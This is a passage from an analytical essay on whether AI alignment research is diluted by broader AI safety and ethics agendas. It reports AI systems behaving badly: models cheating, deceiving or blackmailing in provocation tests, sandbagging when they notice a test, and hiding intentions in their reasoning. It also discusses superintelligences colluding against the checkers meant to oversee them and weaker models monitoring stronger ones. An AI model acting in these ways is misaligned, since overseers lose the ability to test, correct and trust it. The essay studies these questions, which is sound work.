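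Experiments could help answer that question, but so far they don't isolate it. Großmann cites a study by De Marzo and colleagues in which agents counted as aligned if they followed their own default opinion, and pressure to conform drove whole groups to the opposite one. In another, Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a common goal, but private conversations led some of them to pursue conflicting goals and lowered the group's performance. Bajaj and colleagues changed a group's decisions by changing the order in which its members spoke. All three show that interaction can change a group's behavior, but Großmann concedes that none of the studies he cites, including the one with Claude, establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted.

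There are good reasons to think that the individual agents in the Claude experiment were not aligned. An agent has itself behaved badly if it stops writing to a colleague because the colleague raised an ethical concern, or if it approves a plan to spread misinformation. A better model also removed most of the gap in two of the three settings, as one would expect on Christiano's view.

Other parts of the experiment fit Großmann's view better. An intern agent that looked up facts for a harmful proposal may have had no way of knowing their purpose. It was in the same position as a model that writes a phishing email, except that the rest of the organisation supplied the harmful context. Some agents refused to take part, as they were trained to, and the work continued without them.

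A group of agents can be much safer or much more dangerous than a single agent, depending on the organisation's rules for stopping work. Suppose four agents each have an even chance of refusing a harmful task, independently of one another. One agent working alone would stop the task half the time. If the work stops only when all four refuse, the chance of stopping it is 1 in 16. If one refusal is enough, the chance is 15 in 16. Copies of one model would probably tend to refuse the same tasks, which would make both differences from the single agent smaller.

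A fairer test would give every agent the full context and first check that each one behaves well in its own role. If the group still produced harmful results, interaction would be the likely cause. The researchers would have to define good behaviour in advance. Otherwise, someone could call every agent in a failed group misaligned, and no result could prove them wrong. Großmann himself warns against this kind of hindsight. Until someone runs such a test, the existing studies give developers a good reason to examine groups of agents before releasing them, whether the fault lies in the agents or in how they work together.

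## The objection that widening dilutes alignment research

A group of aligned agents may still misbehave, but nobody can assemble one without first aligning the agents. Some researchers conclude that technical alignment has to come first. On this alignment-first view, it is the main bottleneck in making advanced AI safe and should keep its own name, researchers and funding. People who hold the view can accept that competition and safety culture matter, but they worry that a field covering all three will do too little of the alignment work that nobody else is going to do.

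### What Christiano separated from safety

Christiano gave the usual definition of the narrow alignment problem on AXRP (2021), a podcast about research on AI risk. He said that by alignment he means intent alignment, in which the AI tries to do what you want it to do. He added that AI could go badly in other ways.

In a 2018 post he compared an aligned AI to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to help. The assistant may mistakenly buy apples for an employer who prefers oranges, or even build a dangerous AI by accident, and still be aligned. Alignment in this sense concerns a system's motives, not its knowledge or ability, so it covers only part of safety. It is also narrower than control, an older term for coping with an AI whose preferences may differ from its operator's. Control includes locking an AI inside a secure computer, which does nothing to align it.

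Rohin Shah liked this division because he thought it isolated the most urgent problem. He considered the mistakes of a system that is trying to help much less likely to cause human extinction than the actions of a system with other aims. A well-motivated system could also help people with the remaining problems.

Wei Dai, who writes about the philosophical side of AI risk, replied that Christiano's definition of alignment leaves out some urgent problems. A well-meaning AI might corrupt its users' values with irresistible entertainment, or by sincerely making moral arguments that are persuasive but wrong. Christiano conceded that he shouldn't have used a definition to suggest that the problems it excluded were less urgent. He didn't think it obvious that alignment deserved priority over other aspects of safety. His definition therefore shows that alignment is a separate problem, but the view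 that it should come first needs a further argument.

### The case for putting alignment first

That argument comes mainly from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that began working on alignment around 2003, and from researchers with similar views. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky made the argument in *AGI Ruin*, an essay he last revised in May 2025. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any mental task that people can.

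Yudkowsky compares the companies trying to build AGI to the builders of a bridge that leads to a pot of gold. He hears people discuss who should own the bridge and the gold, but not how strong the steel has to be. If nobody can give a superhuman AI the right goals, it makes little difference who owns it. Even a company with an excellent safety culture, a competent regulator and no rivals would lose control of it. Institutions restrain people by watching them and stopping them when they misbehave, but a sufficiently intelligent AI could hide what it was doing until nobody could stop it.

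Hendrycks and Woodside had hoped that AI systems might restrain one another, as governments restrain businesses, but Yudkowsky thinks the natural outcome with 20 superintelligences is that they cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. If one superintelligence designed a machine and another checked the design for danger, the designer could promise the checker half the universe in return for approval. The two might be able to verify each other's promises by examining each other's code. People couldn't verify the promises, so they couldn't take part in such a bargain.

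This is a good reason to doubt that institutions could manage a superintelligence with the wrong goals. But institutions could still be useful before one exists, since a government that could never control such a system might prevent a company from building it.

The alignment-first view also depends on a shortage of qualified people. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that most of the field works on easy problems instead of the ones that decide whether humanity survives. In his example, a newcomer named Alice tries to work out how to extract the knowledge stored in a model, correctly realises after a few months that she is getting nowhere, and moves into technical governance. Another newcomer, Bob, picks something easier, gets small but tangible results, and keeps his funding. The field fills up with people like Bob. Wentworth thinks the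 hard problems take roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, and that university clubs had been recruiting fairly ordinary science undergraduates.

One reviewer called the essay unhelpful on balance, saying that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of the people in a leading training programme and that choosing problems one can make progress on is often sensible. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), which accepts as plausible an estimate of 300 full-time technical safety researchers, also describes the effort as inadequate but treats aligning superhuman systems as a machine learning problem. If that is right, the field needs more machine learning researchers, the group Hendrycks and Woodside set out to recruit.

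Even if Wentworth is right about the skills, his argument only weakly supports the charge of dilution. Bob is a technical researcher, so the field can go wrong without recruiting people from non-technical fields such as law. And if very few people can do the hardest work, most of those who join a wider field would not have done it anyway. Widening does harm if it draws away some of the few who could, or takes money and supervision they need.

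Yudkowsky's third complaint is that the field has no way to recognise real progress. He writes that a billion dollars would mostly buy noise, which would drown out the little progress made elsewhere. Widening the field makes this worse by adding many more ways to appear successful. A better intrusion detector, a more accurate forecast and a new company policy can all be improvements, but none of them is evidence of whether people could direct an AI more intelligent than themselves.

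A narrow definition doesn't supply the missing measure of progress, though. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* (2026), David Krueger, a founding research director at the UK's AI Safety Institute, writes that finding out whether an AI is trustworthy may be much harder than making it trustworthy. He calls this the assurance problem. Developers train a model by rewarding and correcting it, but they can't directly inspect the goals it ends up with. Krueger argues that when a company calls its model aligned, it means that the model seems to the company to be aligned. Researchers who work only on alignment at least know which question they are trying to answer, but they can't yet measure how close they are to answering it.

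### Why MIRI turned to politics

In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It still considered alignment the central difficulty, but it had become so pessimistic about solving it in time that it wanted governments to halt progress toward AI smarter than people. The reaction to ChatGPT and Yudkowsky's public appearances had also persuaded it that politicians and the public were more receptive than it had expected. In a December update, MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend frontier AI research.

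MIRI, the organisation best known for insisting that alignment is difficult, therefore decided that political work was the most useful thing it could do. Its decision weakens the argument that alignment should get the next researcher because it is the hardest problem. If T, the chance of a technical solution in the earlier multiplicative example, is tiny and nobody can raise it soon, delaying AI development may do more good than another attempt at a solution. However, MIRI's conclusion gives little support to the rest of the wider agenda, because MIRI wanted a halt and did not expect better safety culture or auditing to make continued development safe.

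Lisa Thiergart of MIRI dissented in the announcement itself. She thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and that scientific advisers and companies needed technical arguments and safety standards more than philosophical appeals to the public. A commenter objected to giving up on research, estimating that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to the problem and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Slow progress, the commenter argued, may mean only that everyone has the wrong concepts, as when physicists looked for the ether for decades before Einstein did without it. The commenter worried about a growing push toward policy and existing research programmes, and wanted more support for people with their own ideas. This worry is close to the plainest form of the dilution objection, whereas Thiergart's proposal combines technical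 work with governance.

### How the names lost their meaning

The argument about money and people is also about what "AI safety" means, since donors and students who want to work on it have to find out what it includes. In *Alignment and Safety, part one* (2026), Krueger says that people worried about existential risk adopted the term around 2015, in what he sees as an effort to gain legitimacy by including ordinary concerns such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. The effort partly worked, but researchers with no particular interest in human extinction then called themselves AI safety researchers too, and others popularised "existential safety" to recover the original meaning. On this account, the field had already broadened once before the 2021 agenda, and as a result "AI safety" no longer referred specifically to existential risk.

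Yudkowsky disliked the term for another reason. In a 2015 entry for an online reference site, he pointed out that engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety", because making a bridge stay up is part of building it. He thought that pointing an AI in the right direction should likewise be part of building it, not an extra added later.

Nate Soares of MIRI (writing as So8res, 2022) complained in *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* that people who spoke of "safety" were treating part of the problem as the whole. They took the word to mean that a harmless but useless AI would count as success, or that nobody should ever take a risk. He set his own standard of safety low, at no more than a 50 per cent chance of killing over a billion people. He reasoned that anyone who could meet it with an AI powerful enough to end the period of danger would have solved most of the alignment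 problem, and could then improve the odds fairly easily.

A commenter answered, in Hendrycks's terms, that safety is a continuing process with several layers, including monitoring, robustness and alignment. Rob Bensinger of MIRI agreed that success would require all of them, but the two disagreed about what happens after somebody builds a powerful, well-aligned AI. Bensinger thought it would probably have to be used for some decisive action to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. The commenter expected governments and large companies to stay far enough ahead of everyone else to contain the danger. Someone who expects one decisive moment has much more reason to put alignment first than someone who expects to manage the danger for decades.

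"Alignment" has not kept a clear meaning either. Yudkowsky's 2015 entry defined it as the whole topic of building advanced AI so that running it produces good outcomes. Christiano called this a terrible definition, since almost everybody who works on AI believes their work leads to good outcomes. The definition could include AI ethics, and even research that only makes models more capable. Bensinger defended a broad meaning because it keeps researchers' attention on the result they want. People give nearly the same defence for a broad idea of safety, and Christiano's objection applies equally to that.

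The separate name "alignment" kept the technical problem distinct for a while, but commercial use then broadened the word's meaning further. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, continued whatever text it received but did not reliably follow instructions, and developers used techniques from alignment research to turn such models into convenient products. Many researchers began to use "alignment" to mean getting a language model to do what people ask. One recently told Krueger, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". He thinks the same person might have said the reverse five years earlier. *"AI Alignment" is a Dangerously Overloaded Term* distinguishes being able to aim an AI at a chosen goal from choosing a good goal, and reports informal Twitter polls in which people were about evenly split on which of these "alignment" meant.

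### An engineer's review of the ML Safety course

The most specific criticism of the wider agenda came from an engineer in the oil and gas industry, who reviewed the Center for AI Safety's course about a month after its release. In *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* (2022), the engineer praised the course's practical approach and its use of several imperfect barriers against accidents, but often couldn't see how a topic related to AI safety. Woodside, who had helped make the course, added replies to the text.

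| Topic | The engineer's criticism | Woodside's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberdefence | Keeping attackers out seems a different problem from AI with the wrong goals | Thieves could use a responsible developer's models irresponsibly and contribute to a catastrophe |
| Systemic safety | It supports other safeguards but isn't a barrier itself | Some of it is, such as stopping attackers from stealing secrets or taking over models |
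| Robustness | Methods for image classifiers may not help to align future AGI, and may only make models more capable | They give insight into general robustness, and robust models tend to be less accurate |
| Monitoring | Detectors of unusual inputs may not work on more general systems, and detection does not limit the damage from an accident | A detector can catch kinds of input it was not trained on, and can stop an AI from being used where it would be dangerous |
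| Backdoors | Poisoned training data seems unrelated to an AI that deceives people | A backdoor resembles an AI that waits for one particular situation to turn on people, so finding one may help to find the other |
| Detecting proxy gaming | A detector would only show how badly somebody had specified the goal | It could show when a cheap measure departs from a better one that is too expensive to use constantly |
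| Threat models | The course lacks concrete accounts of how today's systems could lead to catastrophe | That section is unfinished and should be complete by the end of the autumn |

Woodside did not reply to the complaints about forecasting and cooperative AI. The engineer agreed that humanity could use better forecasts but didn't see how using machine learning to produce them made machine learning safer. Cooperative AI, the use of AI to help people or groups cooperate, seemed relevant to disasters involving many AI systems, such as the one Critch described, but the engineer doubted that AI would understand such problems any better than economists do. The 2021 agenda's case for forecasting was that leaders with better information are less likely to misuse a powerful technology. That reasoning links forecasting to catastrophic risk but does not strengthen its link to alignment.

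The same is true of the reply about theft. It is a good reason for someone who wants to prevent catastrophe to work on cyberdefence. But the engineer had asked a slightly different question: whether ML safety means preventing AI from having the wrong goals or keeping it away from bad people. The engineer wanted the course to state its problem clearly. Hendrycks and Woodside would presumably answer that ML safety means both. That position is coherent, but students need to be told it, and the engineer still didn't know the answer after finishing the course.

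The engineer also called the four categories fuzzy. In one experiment, researchers trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. This looks like a failure of both robustness, because training had not covered the new situation, and alignment, because the mouse had learned the wrong goal and pursued it competently. A commenter suggested that the course distinguish between keeping abilities and keeping goals in new situations, which would help. Overlapping categories do little harm in a syllabus, but they matter more to a funder who wants to know how much money goes to alignment.

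Another of Woodside's replies shows a deeper disagreement about whether there is one decisive problem or many. The engineer wrote that the course would buy time while others solved "the hard problem". Woodside answered that its creators rejected this description, because there are many hard problems and people have to work on them repeatedly. Most of the syllabus will seem like a distraction to readers who believe in one decisive problem, but not to those who believe in many and wonder why one of them should get most of the attention.

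This is one newcomer's opinion of an unfinished course. The engineer had no experience in machine learning, had watched the videos and browsed the review questions, and warned that the criticisms might reflect ignorance of the field. A commenter suggested that the threat models were missing because the course was partly for people interested only in the technical content, and long arguments about extinction might have driven them away. The engineer thought it would then be better to remove the existential risk chapter than to include famous people's opinions without the arguments. A course may recruit more researchers by saying little about its purpose, but fewer of them will know which problem their work should help to solve.

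### When one kind of alignment works against another

The engineer found the categories unclear, and Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argued that a broad label can also hide a conflict. They describe three ideals that researchers call alignment:

- Task reliability: the AI does what its users or developers want.
- Social judiciousness: the AI does not create or worsen harmful trends in the society that uses it.
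- Takeover avoidance: the AI does not pursue undesirable effects in the real world, such as taking control from people.

A change that improves a model by one standard may make it worse by another. If developers make a model less likely to state falsehoods confidently, its users get more reliable answers and spread less misinformation. But a researcher who fears an AI takeover may worry about any change that makes the model more competent, unless it comes with specific precautions. A model that understands its situation better may make fewer careless mistakes, but it may also find it easier to notice a test and deliberately underperform. Training a model so that its written reasoning never looks objectionable pleases users, but it may teach the model to hide its intentions while leaving the bad behaviour in place.

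Jha and colleagues find a similar difficulty in aims such as preventing gradual disempowerment. A model that contradicts its users' mistaken beliefs could reduce disempowerment by protecting them from becoming trapped in a private fantasy, but it could also increase disempowerment by giving its developer more power over what people believe. An engineer who knows which societal outcome to prevent therefore still doesn't know which property of a model to change, and Jha and colleagues ask researchers to distinguish societal outcomes from model properties.

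They go too far when they argue that no single ideal can unify the three if any measure helps one and harms another. A car designer wants a car to be both light and strong. Thicker steel makes it stronger but heavier, yet the designer still has one overall aim and compromises between the two. "Prevent catastrophe" could unify the wider field in the same way. The examples do show that somebody has to make the compromise, and a person who calls every option "safety" may not notice that one is needed.

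The size of the conflict is also unknown. The paper leaves open how often reducing falsehoods also increases the abilities a model would need to scheme, and whether better awareness of its situation makes a model better at underperforming in tests. Jha and colleagues accept that some measures, such as filtering the training data, may serve both social judiciousness and takeover avoidance with little loss of task reliability. They want researchers to say what they are aligning and to what, and conferences to have separate submission tracks and reviewers. This advice applies equally to a separate alignment field and to a broad field with clear internal divisions.

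### Alliances around a blurred word

Critch's 2024 essay suggests that people whose ideals conflict may keep using the same words because the confusion can be useful. People who want a large alliance have a reason to persuade others that several things they value are really one thing. Critch calls the result a conflationary alliance, and gives "technical safety", "alignment", "security" and "existential safety" as examples of terms that hold such alliances together.

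A campaign for a public AI safety fund might attract an engineer who wants to prevent car crashes, a bank that wants to stop fraud, and an alignment researcher who wants to prevent human extinction. A precise definition of "safety" would lose at least one of them, so the organisers leave it vague. If the campaign succeeds, the supporters will discover their disagreement when they have to divide the money. The alignment researcher may still receive more than a narrower campaign would have raised, since a tenth of a large fund can exceed all of a small one, but the bank may have more influence over the committee that divides the money.

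Krueger's account of "AI safety" around 2015 fits this pattern, with early gains in legitimacy and a later loss of meaning. He adds that the Trump administration and technology companies have since tied the term to "wokeness" and used the association to dismiss concerns about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. An alliance can therefore also attract the opponents of its members.

Critch aimed much of his point at people who treat progress on alignment as automatically good for humanity, and it isn't an argument for the alignment-first view. Researchers who want an obedient product and researchers who want to prevent a takeover both call their work "alignment", and a company can present work on the product as progress against a takeover. One reader of the essay doubted that anybody could reserve the broader term "AI safety" for work on extinction risk, because people who make any kind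 of AI system safer will naturally use it for their work too.

### Whether alignment is still the bottleneck

The alignment-first view was easier to defend when nobody knew how to give an AI anything like human values. By early 2026 some researchers thought this had changed. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and expected current strategies to be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, had lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even if alignment research made no further progress.

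They had substantial reasons. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, so they absorb a good understanding of human values before anyone trains them to behave well. Garriga-Alonso also thinks that models have improved smoothly enough for developers to survive many failures and learn from them, contrary to Yudkowsky's expectation that people must succeed on the first critical try. Researchers can now create misbehaving models to test remedies on, and use weaker, trusted models to watch stronger ones. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, said that basic versions of such oversight had worked better than he expected.

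But Greenblatt also expected many methods to stop working once models are far beyond human ability. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said researchers were still working "on easy mode" because the models were not really superhuman. A supervisor who understands a model's work can correct it, but nobody has shown what to do when the work is too advanced for the supervisor to understand.

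Existing models also give some reason for doubt. Transformer reports that researchers who set out to provoke misbehaviour have found blackmail, deception and cheating. These tests show that models can behave this way, but they don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use. Amodei thinks these problems are particularly likely when AI systems become more powerful than people, because they can then do far more, including hiding their actions. He has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent.

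These results are consistent with the optimists' view, since they expected failures and counted on correcting them. But developers can correct only the failures they notice, and they would notice fewer in a system that was good at hiding its actions. On this evidence, alignment is no longer the near-total mystery it was when MIRI formed its views, but it is still far from solved, and the field can't yet leave it to product teams.

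The technical and political camps in this dispute also overlap. Stuart Russell thinks that safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation, because they would have to make their systems millions of times safer. Greenblatt has written that political will for international coordination, together with heavy investment in safety work, could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7 per cent. Both see the technical problem as a reason to want better institutions, because institutions decide how much time and money the technical work gets.

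### Complementary aims and shared budgets

Supporters of the wider agenda reply that they never proposed to replace alignment. Alignment was one of the four problems listed in 2021 and still has its own section in the textbook. Critch called measures against competitive pressure complementary to aligning individual systems. *Alignment is not all you need* adds that developers rushing to be first might not properly implement even a complete solution to alignment.

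This answers the view that alignment alone is sufficient, but not the complaint about dilution, because complementary kinds of work can still compete for the same money and time. A foundation with one grant left has to choose between an alignment team and a policy institute, and an experienced researcher who supervises a student on auditing has less time for a student on alignment.

Widening the field does not reduce the amount of alignment work if the field grows enough. Suppose alignment's share of the effort falls from 80 to 40 per cent. If the field doubles because the broader aims attract new people and donors, the amount of alignment work stays the same. If the field grows by only half, alignment work falls by a quarter. Hendrycks and Woodside tried to bring in researchers who would not have joined a field openly devoted to existential risk, so growth was part of their plan.

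But the calculation treats all researchers as interchangeable, which Wentworth and Yudkowsky deny. If only a few dozen people can make progress on the hardest problems, losing five of them could outweigh gaining hundreds of others. Separate budgets would reserve money for alignment, but researchers could still spend it on easier problems and call that work alignment. A gifted student might also still find arms control more interesting, and the reply about complementary aims has no rule for when the field should try to persuade that student to work on alignment instead.

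## The objection from ethics and sociotechnical research

Many critics in AI ethics, the study of fairness, accountability, power and harm to particular groups, think machine learning safety has broadened in the wrong direction, while people who put alignment first complain that it has become too broad. People in both camps suspect that the wider agenda confuses the question of whether a system does what it is meant to do with the question of what it ought to do.

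### Accurate loans and fair loans

Yudkowsky thinks that keeping AI from killing everyone and getting banks' AI to make fair loans are different problems that need different thinking, and he wants them to have different names (Albergotti, 2024, *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*).

A lending example shows why the separation is useful. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply to a bank for loans. The bank's model approves 80 per cent of the people who would repay and, by mistake, 20 per cent of those who would not.

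| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 50 | 20 |
| Approved, and would repay | 40 | 16 |
| Approved, but would not repay | 10 | 16 |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 80% | 50% |

The model treats the groups equally by one standard, because it makes mistakes at the same rate in both. It treats them unequally by another, because half of the approved people in group B end up with a debt they can't repay. The bank can't satisfy both standards as long as the model wrongly approves some people and the groups repay at different rates. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) calls the choice between such standards a normative judgement, meaning a judgement about what is right. An engineer can measure the error rates, but the bank can't use measurements to decide which standard to adopt.

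Separating the questions also clarifies who should answer each one. A writer in The Conversation argued that public debate and democratic institutions, rather than technologists, should decide which risks and values count. If both questions are called safety, a developer can present a contested moral choice as a technical result.

Calling something safe already involves a moral choice. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) cites the international safety standard, which defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable and says that society's current values determine what is tolerable. An engineer who calls a car safe, for example, is relying on somebody's decision about how many deaths are acceptable.

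Designers also make moral choices when they decide what a system is meant to do. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that American hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care. Its developers used the past cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Black patients cost less to treat for equivalent conditions because of unequal access to care, so the model underestimated how ill they were. An alignment researcher would call this a bad proxy, and an ethicist would call it discrimination. Both would be right, and both would recommend replacing cost with a different measure. But checking only how accurately the model predicted costs would not have revealed the problem.

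The questions are different, but engineers often need part of an answer to the second before they can answer the first. This is a good reason to say which question a piece of research addresses, but not to assign the questions to two groups who never meet.

### Teaching ethics to machines

Within the wider agenda, the two questions are hardest to separate in machine ethics. The 2021 agenda put it under alignment, the 2022 course taught it, and it fills most of a chapter in the textbook. The argument for including it is that a capable AI will meet situations its makers never considered, and if its instructions don't cover them, it needs some idea of what people value.

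One weakness of this argument is that knowing what is ethical does not guarantee good behaviour. A skilled fraudster, for example, knows what his victims consider honest. Christiano defines alignment by what a system is trying to do, so a model could predict people's moral judgements perfectly and still be misaligned. Moral knowledge would make a well-motivated AI less likely to do harm by mistake, but it could also help a badly motivated one seem trustworthy.

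The other weakness is that somebody has to choose the ethics. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers about aligning AI with human values and found that most never defined "values". The papers relied mainly on preferences. Usually, people pick the better of two answers from a model, and training rewards the model for producing similar answers. If the question is whether to move an elderly parent into a care home, the choice shows which answer somebody liked, but not whether the reason was a sense of duty, a kinder tone or a shorter text. Smart and colleagues also worry that researchers increasingly let other models do the judging, which removes even this limited human input.

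Their sample probably exaggerates the problem. They looked for papers that cited four well-known ones, which are largely about learning from human preferences or feedback, so researchers who think about values differently were less likely to be included.

The textbook discusses law, fairness, wellbeing and preferences as separate things that an AI might respect, rather than reducing values to preferences. It also discusses how to act when one is unsure which moral theory is right. This makes the choice of values explicit, but a company still has to make that choice before training a product that millions of people will use.

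Machine ethics can reasonably count as safety work when it helps an AI recognise harms that almost everybody wants to avoid, such as poisoning a reservoir. But when people reasonably disagree, for instance about how much an adult owes a parent, training an AI to give one answer means taking a side, and calling that training a safety measure would hide the disagreement.

### Whose word "safety" is

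In 2021 Andrus and colleagues described AI safety and fair machine learning as separate fields, the first organized around the danger of extinction and the second around the danger of inequality. Fairness researchers had held their own conference since 2017, while safety researchers still had no independent one. Many people in AI ethics therefore object when safety researchers discuss bias, power and institutions as though these were new subjects, while still treating extinction as the main concern.

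The AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make the harshest version of this criticism in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which Jaiswal (2025) summarises under the same title. Gebru and Torres trace the effort to build AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement by way of transhumanism, which aims to enhance humans with technology. "TESCREAL" is their acronym for seven overlapping sets of beliefs, including transhumanism, effective altruism (the attempt to do the most good with limited resources) and longtermism (the view that the far future matters enormously). They think talk of utopia and talk of extinction both come from this tradition, and that both distract from the people AI is already harming.

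Gebru and Torres also argue that, as a matter of engineering, nobody can design adequate tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, because nobody can list what it should and should not do. Developers can test a system with a defined purpose, such as reading X-rays, against that purpose. Gebru and Torres conclude that developers should build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead.

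The historical argument is the weaker of the two, because a warning can be correct even if the people who first gave it had bad ideas. Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) distinguishes a concept from a conception. Nearly everyone accepts the concept of justice, for example, but people have different conceptions of it. Similarly, someone can want AI to be safe while rejecting a conception of AI safety that gives AGI a grand role in human history.

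The engineering argument doesn't depend on the history, and it is harder to answer. But it is an objection to building AGI, which people who fear extinction can share. MIRI also wants companies to stop, though for very different reasons.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, were less hostile to the idea of AI safety. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), they pointed out that large companies were reportedly investing in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They considered the technical agenda inadequate and wrote that "only a sociotechnical approach can truly limit current and potential dangers". The word "potential" shows that they did not dismiss future risks. They also thought that safe AI must not damage human rights, social justice or democracy.

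Hendrycks's textbook meets only part of this demand, because it covers institutions and competition but leaves many present harms to other writers. Hendrycks can call this a division of labour, but his critics can reply that the division is unequal if governments give money and attention to whatever is called "safety".

Each side accuses the other of changing the meaning of "safety". Nelson told Albergotti that academics and trust-and-safety teams had always used a broad definition, and that the UK government narrowed it in 2023 when it set up an institute for technical problems with future systems. Yudkowsky guessed that researchers on bias were broadening every available word "in an effort to kill anti-extinction efforts", but offered no evidence about their motives. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which has long worked on existential risk, suggested that people worried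 about deepfakes should refer to them by name.

The critics disagree about the word "safety". In November 2023 the US vice president, Kamala Harris, called for action on "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals. Nelson, who wanted to widen the term, approved of this broad definition. Brian Chen of the research institute Data & Society distrusted the term even when it was defined broadly, and objected in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (2023) that the speech still tied policy to the idea of "safe AI".

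### What safety papers count as harm

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) tested the criticism on 69,290 papers that ten major conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Language models classified the papers from their titles and abstracts and found 2,182 about safety and 4,226 about ethics. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

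The definitions produce some of this difference. Catastrophic risk alone did not count as harm to people, so a paper about preventing human extinction could fall among the 89 per cent that mentioned no such harm. The instructions also assigned most research on social bias to ethics. Silva acknowledges the second problem, and so checked the vocabulary of papers about race regardless of their category. Only three of these 254 papers described racial harm in the language of safety.

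Some of the other papers concerned harm done by safety measures. For example, researchers had found that filters for toxic language harm speakers of African American English. This is better evidence than the overall percentages because a filter that blocks harmless messages from one group has failed at its own task. Its designers should want to know that, whatever they think of AI ethics.

Silva's count also complicates the claim that extinction is at the centre of the field, because the published research addresses much more ordinary problems than the field's public warnings do. Only 1.3 per cent of the safety papers were on scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or the control of untrustworthy models, while 72 per cent were on interpretability, attacks on models or alignment training. Researchers may work on the latter topics because they fear extinction, and much of the work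 on catastrophic risk appears outside these conferences.

Catastrophe is more central in AI companies' policies. Most have thresholds for biological weapons, hacking and loss of control, but none for discrimination. Silva found two exceptions, at Nvidia and Cohere. Under Nvidia's policy, cases of "unlawful discrimination at scale" go to an independent ethics committee.

### Why a better model may not make a safer system

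Other critics think that AI safety is still too technical, even after the broadening. In January 2025, 96 experts published the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the risks of general-purpose AI. A week later, Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology replied with *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), which used system safety, the tradition to which Leveson belongs, to criticise the report's basic definitions.

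The report defined a "system" as one or more AI models combined with parts such as a user interface or a content filter. This definition leaves out the user, the user's training and the rules of the workplace. The report also defined safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe thinks these definitions lead people to confuse safety with reliability. A facial recognition system can be perfectly reliable and still be unsafe if a government uses it to persecute the people it identifies. An airline can operate safely with an unreliable weather model because pilots get new measurements during the flight and know how to respond to sudden changes.

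Dobbe would start with the setting where people use the AI. A hospital, for example, would first decide which outcomes it must prevent, such as a patient receiving the wrong dose. It would then work out what preventing them requires of the staff, the procedures and the model. For many dangerous uses, he expects the answer to be a simpler model built for one purpose, or no AI at all. He calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron. He also wants developers to take responsibility for malfunctions they can foresee, because ordinary users can't be expected to notice them.

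This is good advice for a hospital, which can choose its software and train its staff, but it is less helpful for a general-purpose model that is already available to everyone. Someone who asks such a model for help with a biological weapon is not working in an institution that has set safety rules. Developers still have to decide, for all users at once, how the model should respond. Dobbe would presumably say that they should not have released such a model, but that does not help a government deal with the models already in use.

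Kroll and colleagues concentrate on organisations. Their title refers to a common measure of a model's accuracy, the "area under the curve", and to Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety, *Unsafe at Any Speed*. They draw six lessons from past disasters:

- Organisations underestimate risk, for instance by overlooking how one part affects another.
- Incentives reward growth and deadlines over caution.
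- Permanent rush eats into safety margins.
- Employees learn not to bring bad news.
- Safe components can form an unsafe system.
- Managers and designers push responsibility down to operators and users.

Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023, is their example of an organisation that didn't want bad news. About two and a half years earlier, the bank's own test had shown that rising interest rates could badly damage it. The bank changed the assumptions in its risk model and carried on. An AI company would be doing the same if it responded to a failed safety test by changing the test.

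To avoid such failures, Kroll and colleagues want companies to record who made each important decision and why, so that investigators can trace a failure back to it. They want teams preparing a launch to imagine that it has failed and list possible reasons. They also recommend appointing critics who have access to information, protection from retaliation and real influence over decisions. Without that influence, a critic may only make the company look careful. A few engineers warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather, but pressure at NASA and its contractor outweighed their warnings.

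Kroll and colleagues cite work that Hendrycks co-wrote in 2021, along with work by Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as examples of the mistaken belief that AI is too new for traditional ideas about safety. This doesn't fit Hendrycks's later writing, since from 2022 he borrowed heavily from Leveson and put safety culture first. They could more accurately complain that he uses their tradition to study a danger they refuse to discuss. They reject questions about disasters caused by "AI" in general, or by hypothetical future inventions, because they think risk arises when parts interact in a particular, real system. That rejection is too quick, because engineers regularly study the hazards of a reactor before anybody builds it, and Kroll and colleagues themselves recommend imagining disasters in advance.

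### Turning the criticism into engineering

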